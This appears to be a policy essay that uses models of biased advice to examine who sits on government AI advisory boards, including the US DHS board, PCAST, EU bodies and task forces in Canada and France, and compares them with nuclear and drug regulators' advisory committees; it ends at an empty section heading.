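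In this model, a campaigner's known views are useful because they provide a motive to expose an understatement of the risk, although governments tend to treat such views as a reason to keep campaigners off a board. The campaigner must also be able to recognise an understatement. A critic who has never tested the AI system cannot tell that a reported risk of 0.4 should have been 0.5, and the government is then left with a dispute between two interested parties that it cannot settle. If an unbiased outsider were equally well informed, the government would not need the executive's account of the risk.

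### Letting the companies decide

The same mathematics provides an argument for self-regulation. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares taking a biased insider's advice with handing her the decision, and finds that handing it over is better as long as her bias is not too large relative to the original decision-maker's uncertainty. An executive who makes the decision herself has no reason to hide information, so she uses everything she knows. Her response is always off by her bias, b, which makes the squared error b². At a bias of 0.1, the squared error is 0.01, about a third of what remains when she only advises.

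The government can also set a minimum response and let companies choose anything above it. Jain and Roy's results imply an error of b² − (4/3)b³ for the best such minimum when b is at most 0.5. The table gives the share of the government's uncertainty that each arrangement removes. The table's critic knows the true risk and has a bias of b in the opposite direction.

| Bias (b) | Executive advises | Executive and critic advise | Companies decide | Companies decide above a minimum |
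|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | Over 99% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 99% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 94% | 52% | 65% |
| 0.25 | None | 88% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.3 | None | 78% | Worse than no advice | 35% |

Self-regulation beats a lone executive's advice whenever that advice is at all informative, and it beats having no advice until b reaches about 0.29. Beyond that point, the government would do better to ignore the industry and guess. The minimum helps most when the bias is large, but it binds only when the risk is low. In the high-risk cases that a safety policy is meant to address, the companies' response still falls short by the full b. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes things worse unless the conflict is extreme. A government that says it will let companies decide but might overrule them may get the slanted reports it was trying to avoid.

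Advocates of an AI self-regulatory body can fairly cite this result against a board of executives. The argument is much weaker against a board with informed members on both sides, which does better than self-regulation at every bias in the table. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* reaches a similar conclusion about a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. If the senior official has the opposite bias, the minister can sometimes do better by keeping the decision than by delegating it.

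### How the assumptions fail for AI risk

Nobody can measure b, the size of a board member's bias. A declaration of interests may reveal that a member owns $50 million of shares in an AI developer, but nobody can convert that into a distance on a scale of responses. Suppose the government thinks an executive's bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.2. When she says the risk is below 0.7, the government believes her, but she says this whenever the risk is below 0.8. The government expects her advice to remove 63% of its uncertainty, but the advice removes only 45%.

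That is more than the 27% it would get if it knew her true bias, because she would then lose most of her credibility. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) notes that transparency is the most common recommendation for conflicts of interest, but Jain and Roy cite several models in which the person taking advice does better when the adviser's bias stays hidden. This is a poor argument for secrecy on a public board, because a government can appoint someone else, or find a critic with the opposite bias, only if it knows members' interests.

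The bias also varies with the subject. AI companies and governments both want to stop thieves stealing an AI model, but they may disagree sharply about holding back a profitable one. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on this kind of partial conflict. A manager chose one of three projects, and only a worker knew which was best. In three of four situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it when they clashed. Their messages were more informative than the simpler versions of the theory predict, and it seems this was partly because a modest number of managers took them at face value. Managers often kept the decision for themselves.

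The experiment is weak evidence of how honest executives would be, because the stakes in a laboratory are tiny compared with an AI company's. It does suggest that a board should decide topic by topic how far to trust them. This is difficult because workers in the fourth situation had a strong incentive to pretend they were in one of the others, and an executive can likewise present a commercial objection as a technical one.

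In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it. Much of what AI companies know is easier to verify, because officials can ask to see records such as test results and incident reports. Lying about these is risky, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite work by the economist Navin Kartik showing that advice can be more informative when lying hurts the adviser. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* also describes a separate line of theory in which advisers can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. A government dealing with such an adviser can treat silence as a bad sign.

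A company may still do better by staying silent. Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried about what happens to a developer that discloses a risk before it has a remedy. Without legal protection, the developer may have strong reasons to suppress the information. Adding an outside expert can make this worse. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) finds that when disclosing evidence is costly, an adviser conceals more if the decision-maker will also hear from someone else. Krishna and Morgan's case for a critic therefore applies best to claims that nobody can document, such as those about a company's intentions and release plans, which are also the subjects executives know most about.

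The standard calculation assumes that a response that is too strong does as much harm as one that is too weak by the same amount. Few people would accept that for AI risk, where too strong a response might delay a product by two months and too weak a response might let someone make a pathogen. If the weak response does nine times as much harm, the government will respond three-quarters of the way up any range the executive gives it, instead of halfway. This makes her even less willing to admit to a high risk, and she can no longer convey anything once her bias reaches 0.125, half the usual limit. The point at which self-regulation becomes worse than no advice also halves, to about 0.14, so a government can tolerate less bias in its advisers the more it fears a catastrophe.

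These calculations assume that the executive knows the true risk, which no real executive does. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes translating an AI model's benchmark scores into a quantitative risk as an open problem. Partial knowledge reduces the value of a biased adviser's advice more than one might expect, because an unsure adviser's estimates vary less, which makes the same bias larger relative to that variation. If an executive knows half the answer, her estimates are spread evenly over their range, and her bias is 0.1, her advice removes about 26% of the government's uncertainty, compared with 63% if she knew everything. An unbiased outsider who knew little more than a quarter of the answer would do as well.

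## How governments have filled AI advisory boards

Since 2023, governments seeking advice on AI have tried a mixed board with an executive majority, a council made up almost entirely of executives, separate bodies for experts and stakeholders, and task forces that finish within months. No government appears to have set out to match executives with equally well-informed critics, as theory recommends.

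| Board | Size | Executives | Who chose the members, and how | Task | Output by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Homeland Security board, 2024 | 22 | 13 (59%) | The secretary of homeland security, by invitation | Safe use of AI in critical infrastructure | Voluntary framework after seven months |
| PCAST, 2026 | 13 at first, up to 24 allowed | 12 of the first 13 (92%) | The president, by appointment | Science and technology policy, and since October a report on AI risk | No AI risk report yet |
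| EU Scientific Panel, 2026 | 60 | None from AI developers | The European Commission, after an open call | Advice and warnings on general-purpose models | Special meeting on loss of control |
| EU Advisory Forum, 2026 | 174 | Some, balanced against non-commercial members | The European Commission, from among stakeholders | Advice on standards and on applying the AI Act | Annual report required |
| Canada's task force, 2025 | 27 | About half | The AI minister, by invitation | Ideas for a national strategy in 30 days | Separate reports by members |
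| France's committee, 2023 | 15 | About half | The prime minister, by invitation | Advice on AI policy in six months | 25 recommendations |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 40 | Few | The General Assembly, after an open call | Scientific assessments of AI | Annual report required |

The executives in the table include former company heads and investors. The Canadian and French figures are approximate because they also include senior company staff.

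### The US Homeland Security board of 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the secretary of homeland security to set up a board with AI experts from the private sector, academia and government. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, named 22 members the following April and chaired the board himself. Thirteen of them ran companies. Seven of those companies build AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Adobe. The other six were Cisco, Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, the defence company Northrop Grumman, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD.

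The other nine were a governor, a mayor, the president's science adviser, four people from civil rights and policy organisations, and two AI specialists. The specialists were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rumman Chowdhury, who ran a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The board had more airline and oil executives than people who tested AI models for a living outside AI companies.

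Within days, critics objected that the heads of AI companies would be advising the government on how to handle their own products. Mayorkas replied that the members understood that the board's mission was not to develop their businesses. He wanted practical advice on using AI in power grids, pipelines and transport, and he thought this required both the people who build the technology and the people who use it. He deliberately excluded social media companies, so Meta had no seat despite being a large AI developer.

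His defence has some force given the board's purpose. An airline and its AI supplier each want the other to be responsible for any faults in the system. Their executives therefore have conflicting interests, and each knows enough to notice when the other is wrong or misleading. But this doesn't protect passengers if both companies would prefer a weaker rule, which is presumably one reason the board included civil rights organisations. Those organisations could object, but few of them could have checked a technical claim.

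The board's main product, published in November 2024, was a voluntary framework that divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers were to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure. Operators were to keep people in control of important decisions and tell the public how they used AI.

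The call for independent assessment is somewhat surprising, since companies might prefer to avoid it. But it was a small concession for the members, because eight of the companies on the board had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 that included outside testing before release. The framework's weakness is not good evidence against the executives, because the department had no general power to compel AI developers. A board of professors would probably have produced something voluntary too, though perhaps with stricter tests.

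President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees at about the same time. The board's members included some of the most powerful people in American business, but they did not preserve it through the change of president, though they may not have tried. This weakens the argument that famous executives should be appointed because politicians listen to them. Two of the members, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, were on Trump's science council 14 months later.

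### The president's council of 2026

Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) promised scientists and technologists from industry, academia and government, and gave the council the job of promoting American innovation and competitiveness. The order itself required members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", in words that AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) quotes. (AERA is the American Educational Research Association.)

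The Trump administration took 14 months to name anyone to its science panel. The first 13 members included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, two leaders of the software company Oracle, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the heads of two nuclear energy companies. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* put the combined wealth of the corporate chiefs at more than $900 billion.

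Michael Kratsios, who chairs the council with David Sacks, said it brought together "America's brightest minds". Both men justified the choice of members by saying they wanted advice on keeping the United States ahead. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Nature that a council's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities. This council's members worked in AI, quantum computing and fusion. AI and quantum computing head the administration's list of research priorities, and the administration also wants to quadruple the country's nuclear power by 2050. The council makes sense as a panel on how to build more of these technologies quickly.

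Earlier councils had very different memberships. By Nature's count, President Biden's had 28 members besides its chairs, with 19 from academia and nine from industry and government. Its members worked in fields from agriculture to immunology. According to Rock-Torcivia, 20 of its 30 members belonged to the National Academies and 14 were women, compared with two women on the new council.

Party does not explain the change, because Trump's first council was also different. Taylor counts eight university scientists among the 15 people who served on it. Of the seven from industry, five were chief technology officers or heads of research and only two were chief executives. Nature lists seven academics and six people from industry, perhaps because it counted members at one time rather than everyone who served. Academics were the majority on either count.

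In addition to the financial stakes that the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to, Rock-Torcivia reports that Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and that Google was defending several federal competition cases. The donations show that the companies wanted the president's goodwill, and an adviser who has to bring him bad news might be reluctant to risk it. They are poor evidence, though, of how anyone would judge an AI risk.

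The membership list may be less of a concern because, according to Nature, subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare its reports. If that continues, people who do not own shares in Nvidia may write most of the text. But the members would still decide what to ask for, what to cut and what to sign, and those decisions matter a great deal in a report about risk.

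For a long time the council's membership hardly mattered, because the council did nothing in public. Congresswoman Valerie Foushee complained in a letter that the administration's science and technology highlights for 2025 did not mention the council. Rock-Torcivia reported in March 2026 that the council's first recommendations were due within 90 days. More than seven months later, the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026) announced that the council was about to hold its first meeting.

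### The report on AI risk

By then the council already had a much harder job. In early October 2026 Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the task force has no statutory authority, and its leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm Marc Andreessen co-founded.

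At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and agreed to commission the report from PCAST. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The charter started a 120-day window that ends on 12 February 2027. PCAST, which had not yet met and whose members mostly run companies, therefore had at most four months to assess AI risk in three areas.

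Its knowledge is patchy in all three.

The members are best suited to advise on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Oracle, Google and Dell sell computers and software that much of the country relies on, and their leaders have had to think about attacks for decades. The members are least suited to advise on biosecurity. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained in March that the council had "not a single biologist", though he was concerned about the biotechnology race rather than AI helping someone make a pathogen. One member runs a neurotechnology start-up and another used to run an agricultural technology company, but neither job is much preparation for advising on that risk.

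The council has an odd gap in the third area, the control and accountability of AI models. Its 13 members include people from Google and Meta but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, which make two of the most capable families of models. The council therefore has the conflicts of interest that come with executives, but only part of the inside knowledge that is supposed to justify accepting those conflicts.

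Some members also helped shape the policy that the report is meant to inform. In September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord with Trump, promising stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and oversight of AI development by their boards. A source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) said Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before. Three of the six companies have a leader or founder on PCAST. If PCAST's report found that voluntary pledges were not enough to keep models under control, Zuckerberg would be signing a criticism of an accord he had helped to start.

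The government will also hear from groups outside the council. When Trump announced the task force, he said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Those groups can correct the council's mistakes if they see a draft, but they can do little about a risk that the council omits and they have never heard of.

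As of early December, the council appears to have the same 13 members, and the report is still to come. *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), posted on 3 December, treats the 120-day assessment as still under way. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) promised additional members "in the near future", and the 11 empty seats would be enough to fill the gaps. Adding three biologists, three people who test models, and one engineer each from OpenAI and Anthropic would still leave three seats empty. Executives would remain a majority, with 12 of 21 members.

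### A proposal for the industry to regulate itself

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were meanwhile planning their own standards body, reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

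This body would set standards for its members instead of advising officials, so it would not be an advisory board. But it still bears on who should sit on one. If the companies write their own standards, the government's advisers would have to check those standards, which calls for technical experts with no stake in the result.

The companies modeled their proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers, but the new body would be weaker. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator that Clayton used to chair, has to approve its rules. An AI company could decline to join the new body, and no federal agency has the equivalent power over that body's standards.

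Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, thinks self-regulation could work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicts that Clayton will give the six signatories of the accord an implicit go-ahead. But he worries that whoever sets the standards also decides what counts as safety. He expects that the companies, if left alone, would measure whether AI can develop itself, how much it can do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and whether people can control it. National security officials might care more about whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups about whether it leaks personal information.

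Nguyen credits FINRA's thousands of members and its independent board, which includes public-interest directors, with limiting capture by a few large firms. He would let the AI body start with the six companies, then add hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public interest groups. These added members would advise on the standards, and if the companies ignored their advice, they could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer. He also wants a national laboratory or similar research centre to work with the body on what to measure.

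This arrangement comes closer than any of the actual boards to seating informed critics opposite executives. Banks and hospitals would suffer the consequences of a faulty model, and a national laboratory could test one. But the critics would have only an advisory role in a body where the companies make the decisions. A hospital that depends on a company's model may also hesitate to criticize it publicly. The arrangement would get what power it has from the appeal to an overseer, but the task force that would name the overseer has no statutory authority to give.

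### Separate bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act provides for two groups of advisers, and the European Commission appointed both in June 2026. The Scientific Panel provides independent expertise, and the Advisory Forum represents the views of companies and other stakeholders. In Washington, the same 13 people are supposed to both provide expertise and represent industry.

The Commission published an open call for members of the panel in June 2025 and took applications until September. Anyone could apply, which was not true of the American boards. Choosing by invitation favors chief executives, because ministers can only invite people they have heard of. The AI Act required members to have expertise in AI, be independent of AI developers, and be able to do the work diligently, accurately and objectively.

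According to the European Commission, no country could have more than three nationals on the panel, and when two candidates were equally qualified, the Commission favoured the one from the under-represented gender. The panel includes at least one national of each of the 27 member states. Ten members come from outside the EU and its close partners Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, including two each from Britain, Canada and the United States.

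Quotas like these exclude some well-qualified people. Many of those with the most experience of testing advanced models live in San Francisco or London, but the panel could take only three Americans and three Britons, however good the fourth was. With 60 seats, the panel probably lost little expertise this way. A board of a dozen that tried to represent every region would have lost much more.

The selection covered eight technical areas: the capabilities of general-purpose models, methods of assessing risk, ways to reduce it, misuse, offensive cyber risks, the developers' own security, new systemic risks and the measurement of computing power. Most members are academics. Others work for civil society groups, independent research organisations or bodies linked to the public sector.

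Company employees were barred, but some members had inside experience. Jacob Hilton and Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and other members test developers' unreleased models as part of their jobs. Even when former employees' knowledge of the models is out of date, they know how a company decides to release one, what its staff argue about and which documents to ask for. That knowledge may be more useful to a board than knowing about upcoming products.

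The panel also has more control over itself than the American boards have had. Its members nominated their own chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. Mayorkas chaired the Homeland Security board himself, and Trump chose both of PCAST's chairs.

On 9 October 2026, four months after its appointment, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models. It also discussed whether people will still be able to monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. PCAST, appointed ten weeks before the panel, had not met. The White House decides when the council meets, so it would be unfair to blame the executives for that. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, lists no formal alerts or reports, so outsiders cannot yet judge the quality of its advice.

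A separate forum for stakeholders made sense because the panel's work can lead to action against a particular company. Members vote on whether to warn the AI Office about a model. An engineer from Google would have a conflict of interest in voting on a warning about a Google model, and might be no more neutral about an Anthropic model. The forum still lets companies advise the Commission, especially on technical standards and the cost of meeting them. The AI Act requires the forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, as well as small and large companies. EU agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights have permanent seats, as do the standards bodies.

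The forum's weakness is its size. If each of the 174 members spoke for five minutes, the meeting would last fourteen and a half hours. Real work will have to happen in smaller groups, where companies with staff to spare will have an advantage over a charity with two employees. The European Commission has also blurred the distinction it was trying to draw between the two bodies by describing the forum's advice, like the panel's, as "independent", even though many of the forum's members are there because they are not independent.

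Splitting the groups also means that experts and executives do not have to argue with each other. If a company tells the forum that a test would take its engineers six months, the panel members who know whether that is true will hear the claim only if someone at the Commission notices it and passes it on, which an understaffed office might not do.

### Task forces in Canada and France

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, set up a task force in September 2025 to contribute to a new national AI strategy. Its 27 members had 30 days from the start of October. They worked in small groups on eight themes. Six concerned growth: research, adoption, commercialisation, investment, skills and infrastructure. One theme was security and another was safe AI and public trust.

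More than a hundred organisations and individuals signed an open letter criticising the task force for leaning towards industry and the consultation for moving too fast. They were right about the membership, since about half the members came from companies or investment firms and others ran groups that promote technology businesses. But this lean followed from the questions the minister asked. Six of the eight were about growing the industry, so the minister naturally invited people from that industry to answer them.

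The three members of the group on safety and trust were a dean of engineering, a scholar of media and technology policy, and Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Pineau had been a respected university researcher for years and very likely knew more about how models fail than the other two, but she also had a senior job at a company that the safety policy would affect. Adding a technical expert from outside the companies would have cost the government almost nothing and given the group someone to check her claims. Sam Ramadori of LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safe AI, was on the task force, but in the security group.

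Members submitted separate reports instead of agreeing on one text, and the government received more than 11,000 responses from the public. Separate reports let a reader see who recommended what and discount it accordingly. But they also leave the minister free to pick whichever he likes, while a recommendation signed by both executives and their critics is much harder to ignore.

In September 2023 the French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, appointed a committee of 15 on generative AI, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot. Its members included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI developer less than six months old. Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, also sat on the committee, as did academics and a trade unionist.

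In March 2024 the French committee delivered 25 recommendations, including about €5 billion a year of investment over five years. While it was working, the government resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act negotiations, and Mistral also argued against them. Seats on the committee may have made little difference to the government's position, because the government had its own reasons to protect a promising French company and Mistral could lobby ministers directly. If so, changing who sits on advisory boards may not solve the problem of influence.

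### What the outputs can tell us

The boards' outputs do vary with their membership. Those with many executives produced a voluntary framework in the United States and a call for investment in France, while the panel without any company employees called a special meeting about loss of control. This will convince people who already believe that executives weaken safety advice.

It should not convince anyone else, because the governments chose the task and the members together. France wanted to know how to catch up in AI, so it appointed people who could help and received a plan for catching up. The EU had a law to enforce, so it appointed people who could examine models. The mandate alone could explain both results. Evans remarked that PCAST's membership follows the president's priorities. The same is probably true of all these boards, so a board's composition may reflect what the government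 wants rather than shape the advice it receives.

The earlier PCAST was full of academics, and PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the AI report it considered in April 2024 was about using AI to speed up research. Judging by the report's title alone, this council of professors was as keen on the technology as a chief executive would be. It had been asked a different question from the one the present council faces.

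The table also has only seven boards, and they differ in country, year, size, length of service, legal powers and the state of AI when they met. The members of a board that reported in March 2024 had not seen models that can do a day's skilled work unaided, and their recommendations would look relaxed today whoever had written them. Two boards closed because they had finished their work, and a third because the government changed. The other four have been running for less than a year.

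As soon as a government names a board's members, readers can see which expertise is missing. Examples include the lack of a biologist on PCAST and the shortage of independent model testers on the Homeland Security board. A missing specialist does not prove that a board's advice was bad, but it helps readers decide which chapter of its report to check first.

Better comparisons may come from the EU. If the panel and the forum both give an opinion on the same question, such as which models count as posing a systemic risk, they will be working under the same law, in the same year and with the same models in view. Their roles would still differ, but far less than those of a French committee and an American council. The most informative recommendations in PCAST's report will be those that would cost its members' own companies money. A call for more biosecurity research would cost Nvidia and Meta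 nothing, but a recommendation that the government should be able to delay a model's release would cost Meta a good deal. If 12 executives signed the second recommendation, that would be strong evidence against the simplest form of the case for keeping executives off these boards.

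## How other safety-critical sectors choose their advisers

AI advisory boards are too new to judge by their results, but governments have taken outside advice on reactors, medicines and aircraft for decades. Regulators in these fields treat industry very differently. The European Medicines Agency bars drug companies' employees from its committees, while the US Federal Aviation Administration invites airlines and aircraft makers to help write its rules. Much of the difference comes from what each regulator wants advice about.

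### Nuclear reactors

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The Atomic Energy Act requires the ACRS to exist, so only Congress can abolish it, whereas a president can create or abolish a body like PCAST by executive order.

Congress gave the committee that protection after a dispute over a reactor in Michigan, which *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The committee already existed, but only because the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had chosen to set it up. The committee said in an internal report that it did not have enough information to tell whether the reactor would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had to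 promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, issued a conditional permit that August anyway. Partly because of this controversy, according to Nourbakhsh (2023), Congress passed a law in 1957 requiring the committee to review every application for a commercial reactor. The law also made the committee's reports public, as the NRC recounts, so the Atomic Energy Commission could still reject the committee's advice but could no longer do so in private.

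Insurers and reactor manufacturers supported the change, testifying that the committee was good for safety. Insurers would have to pay for an accident, so they had a commercial reason to want to learn of safety problems early.

The committee's statute, *42 USC 2039*, allows up to 15 members. The NRC's commissioners appoint them to four-year terms, and the members choose their own chair. The NRC's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026) lists the fields they should cover, including accident analysis, nuclear fuels, reactor physics, high-temperature materials, earthquakes, digital controls and human error. When the NRC advertised a single vacancy in May 2026, it asked in its *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026) for someone familiar with coolants such as gas, liquid metals and molten salts, because companies now want to build reactors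 that use them. Any US citizen with the right record and about 100 days a year to spare could apply. PCAST's members, by contrast, were chosen before the question about AI risk came up.

People who have worked in the nuclear industry can join the ACRS. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, is an industry consultant with more than 40 years' experience in the field, according to the NRC. Candidates may have a financial interest in companies that the NRC regulates, but the NRC considers how much that interest would limit their work on the committee and may require them to sell shares or give up contracts before they start. This test is sensible because even an excellent engineer is of little use to the committee if conflicts of interest keep them out of half its reviews.

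Under the NRC's *Bylaws* (2026), members who still have a conflict may ask factual questions, correct colleagues' misunderstandings and offer technical insights. They may not praise or criticise the work under review, suggest changes to the report that reflect their own views, or vote. The final report should name anyone who withdrew. No member may review work they did outside the committee.

These rules let the committee use a conflicted member's knowledge without giving that member a say in the result. But a well-timed technical insight can influence the result as much as a criticism can. The committee's chairman can also waive the restrictions in writing after consulting the NRC's lawyers, so one member may decide how strictly to treat another.

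Bowen and colleagues give several examples of the committee improving a design. In 1959 it would not call a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, safe without a more substantial containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. Between 2016 and 2020 it discussed a small reactor designed by the company NuScale at 40 meetings. It concluded that NuScale could build the reactor without undue risk, but listed several problems to revisit. NuScale had changed the design to address them by the time it applied for approval of a more powerful version in 2022. Bowen and colleagues also report that the NRC had adopted or planned to adopt about 85% of the committee's 2023 recommendations in full, though this is weaker evidence because a committee can get a high adoption rate by asking for little.

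The committee now has less to do. President Trump's order of 23 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) told the NRC to cut the committee's "personnel and functions" to the minimum the law requires and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected in Government Executive (2025) that the committee had added members and expertise to deal with new types of reactor and would now have to shed members. The committee had 12 members in 2023. The NRC's January 2026 list names nine, who lead reviews of 14 reactor designs, but it may leave some members out.

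On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule to write the cuts into its regulations. It takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives "significant adverse comments" by 17 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the rule as "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". According to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, the committee will no longer automatically review applications to extend a reactor's licence, of which the NRC expects 85. It will also lose the power to start general studies without the commissioners' approval.

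Both the NRC's chairman and Halnon support the rule. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a copy of the NRC's announcement, Halnon calls it "reflective of our mission". There is a reasonable case for part of it. Bowen and colleagues, one of whom used to chair the NRC, also think that some reviews add little, especially reviews of designs the NRC has already approved. But they want the committee itself to decide which ones to skip, and their figures do not suggest that it was holding the industry up. Its reviews took about 3% of the time needed to license a new reactor under a combined licence, and about 11% for two recent construction permits. (These figures leave out the time that companies and NRC staff spent preparing.)

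Losing the power to choose its own subjects could matter more than losing the licence extensions. In 1966 the committee pointed out that nobody had paid enough attention to emergency planning, and the NRC eventually set minimum requirements for it. Gayed reports that the new rule puts emergency planning beyond the plant, among other subjects, outside the committee's scope.

### Medicines

Drug regulators face a similar problem to AI regulators, because the company that makes a product usually tests it and sees the results first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has about 30 advisory committees to help it judge that evidence. At a typical meeting, the company presents its case and answers questions, the FDA's scientists present their own analysis, and members of the public speak. The committee then discusses the evidence and often votes on whether the benefits outweigh the risks,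 but the FDA makes the final decision.

The FDA chooses the voting members of its advisory committees, most of whom are doctors, statisticians and other researchers from universities and hospitals. It appoints them as special government employees and screens their finances. Industry usually has one nonvoting seat. When that seat is vacant, the FDA asks interested trade groups to agree on someone to fill it. This person represents the whole industry, and on drug committees the law requires someone from a part of the industry that the decision does not directly affect. FDA regulations require industry representatives to show restraint and not put undue pressure on other members. The committees also have consumer representatives, who vote on drugs but not on medical devices.

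This system developed because the FDA did not have enough specialists. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove their drugs worked. The FDA then had to assess thousands of drugs already on sale, so it asked the National Academy of Sciences to assemble panels of outside experts. A 1976 law on medical devices gave industry and consumers their non-voting seats on the device panels.

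In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as members of its advisory committees, wherever the law allowed. He thought their membership made the agency look too close to the companies, and he wanted more patients and carers to serve.

The announcement changed less than it seemed to. The industry representatives had no vote to lose, and the law still required their seats on drug and device committees. An FDA committee without one would lose a person who could say, for example, that a trial the members wanted would take eight years to recruit enough patients. But the company that makes the product is in the room and can say that itself. Makary's policy also did nothing about university doctors who take consulting fees from drug companies, and they do have votes. (Researchers have compared such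 members' votes with their financial ties.)

A government can also avoid a committee's membership rules by consulting people outside the committee. In 2025 the FDA convened several panels outside its committee system, on subjects such as hormone treatment for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy. Critics complained that the FDA had picked people who already agreed with one another, without the usual public checks on balance and conflicts of interest.

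The European Medicines Agency gives industry no seat on the committee that assesses medicines for people. Each EU country nominates one member and an alternate, often from its own drug regulator, and the committee can add up to five more people to fill gaps in its expertise. The European Commission makes the binding decision on whether to approve a medicine.

For people who do not currently work for a drug company, the EMA's restrictions depend on the type of interest. Someone who led the development of a medicine can never help assess it, and a former drug company executive can never assess that company's products. Most other past interests, such as consulting, lead to restrictions that end after three years, but a restriction for owning shares in a drug company ends as soon as the person sells them. The restrictions also depend on the role. An expert who cannot be the lead assessor of a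 medicine because of his or her interests may still be able to sit in on other discussions, and the EMA can invite someone with a serious conflict to answer questions as a witness and then leave.

An interest in a rival's product can be as serious as an interest in the product itself. In March 2024 the EU's highest court annulled a refusal to authorise Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, because one of the experts the European Medicines Agency had consulted was leading research on a competing treatment. The conflict was enough to raise a legitimate doubt about the expert's impartiality, so the court did not need proof of actual bias. The same reasoning supports the EU's rule barring employees of any AI developer from its panel, whichever company's model the panel is judging.

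### Spaceflight and aviation

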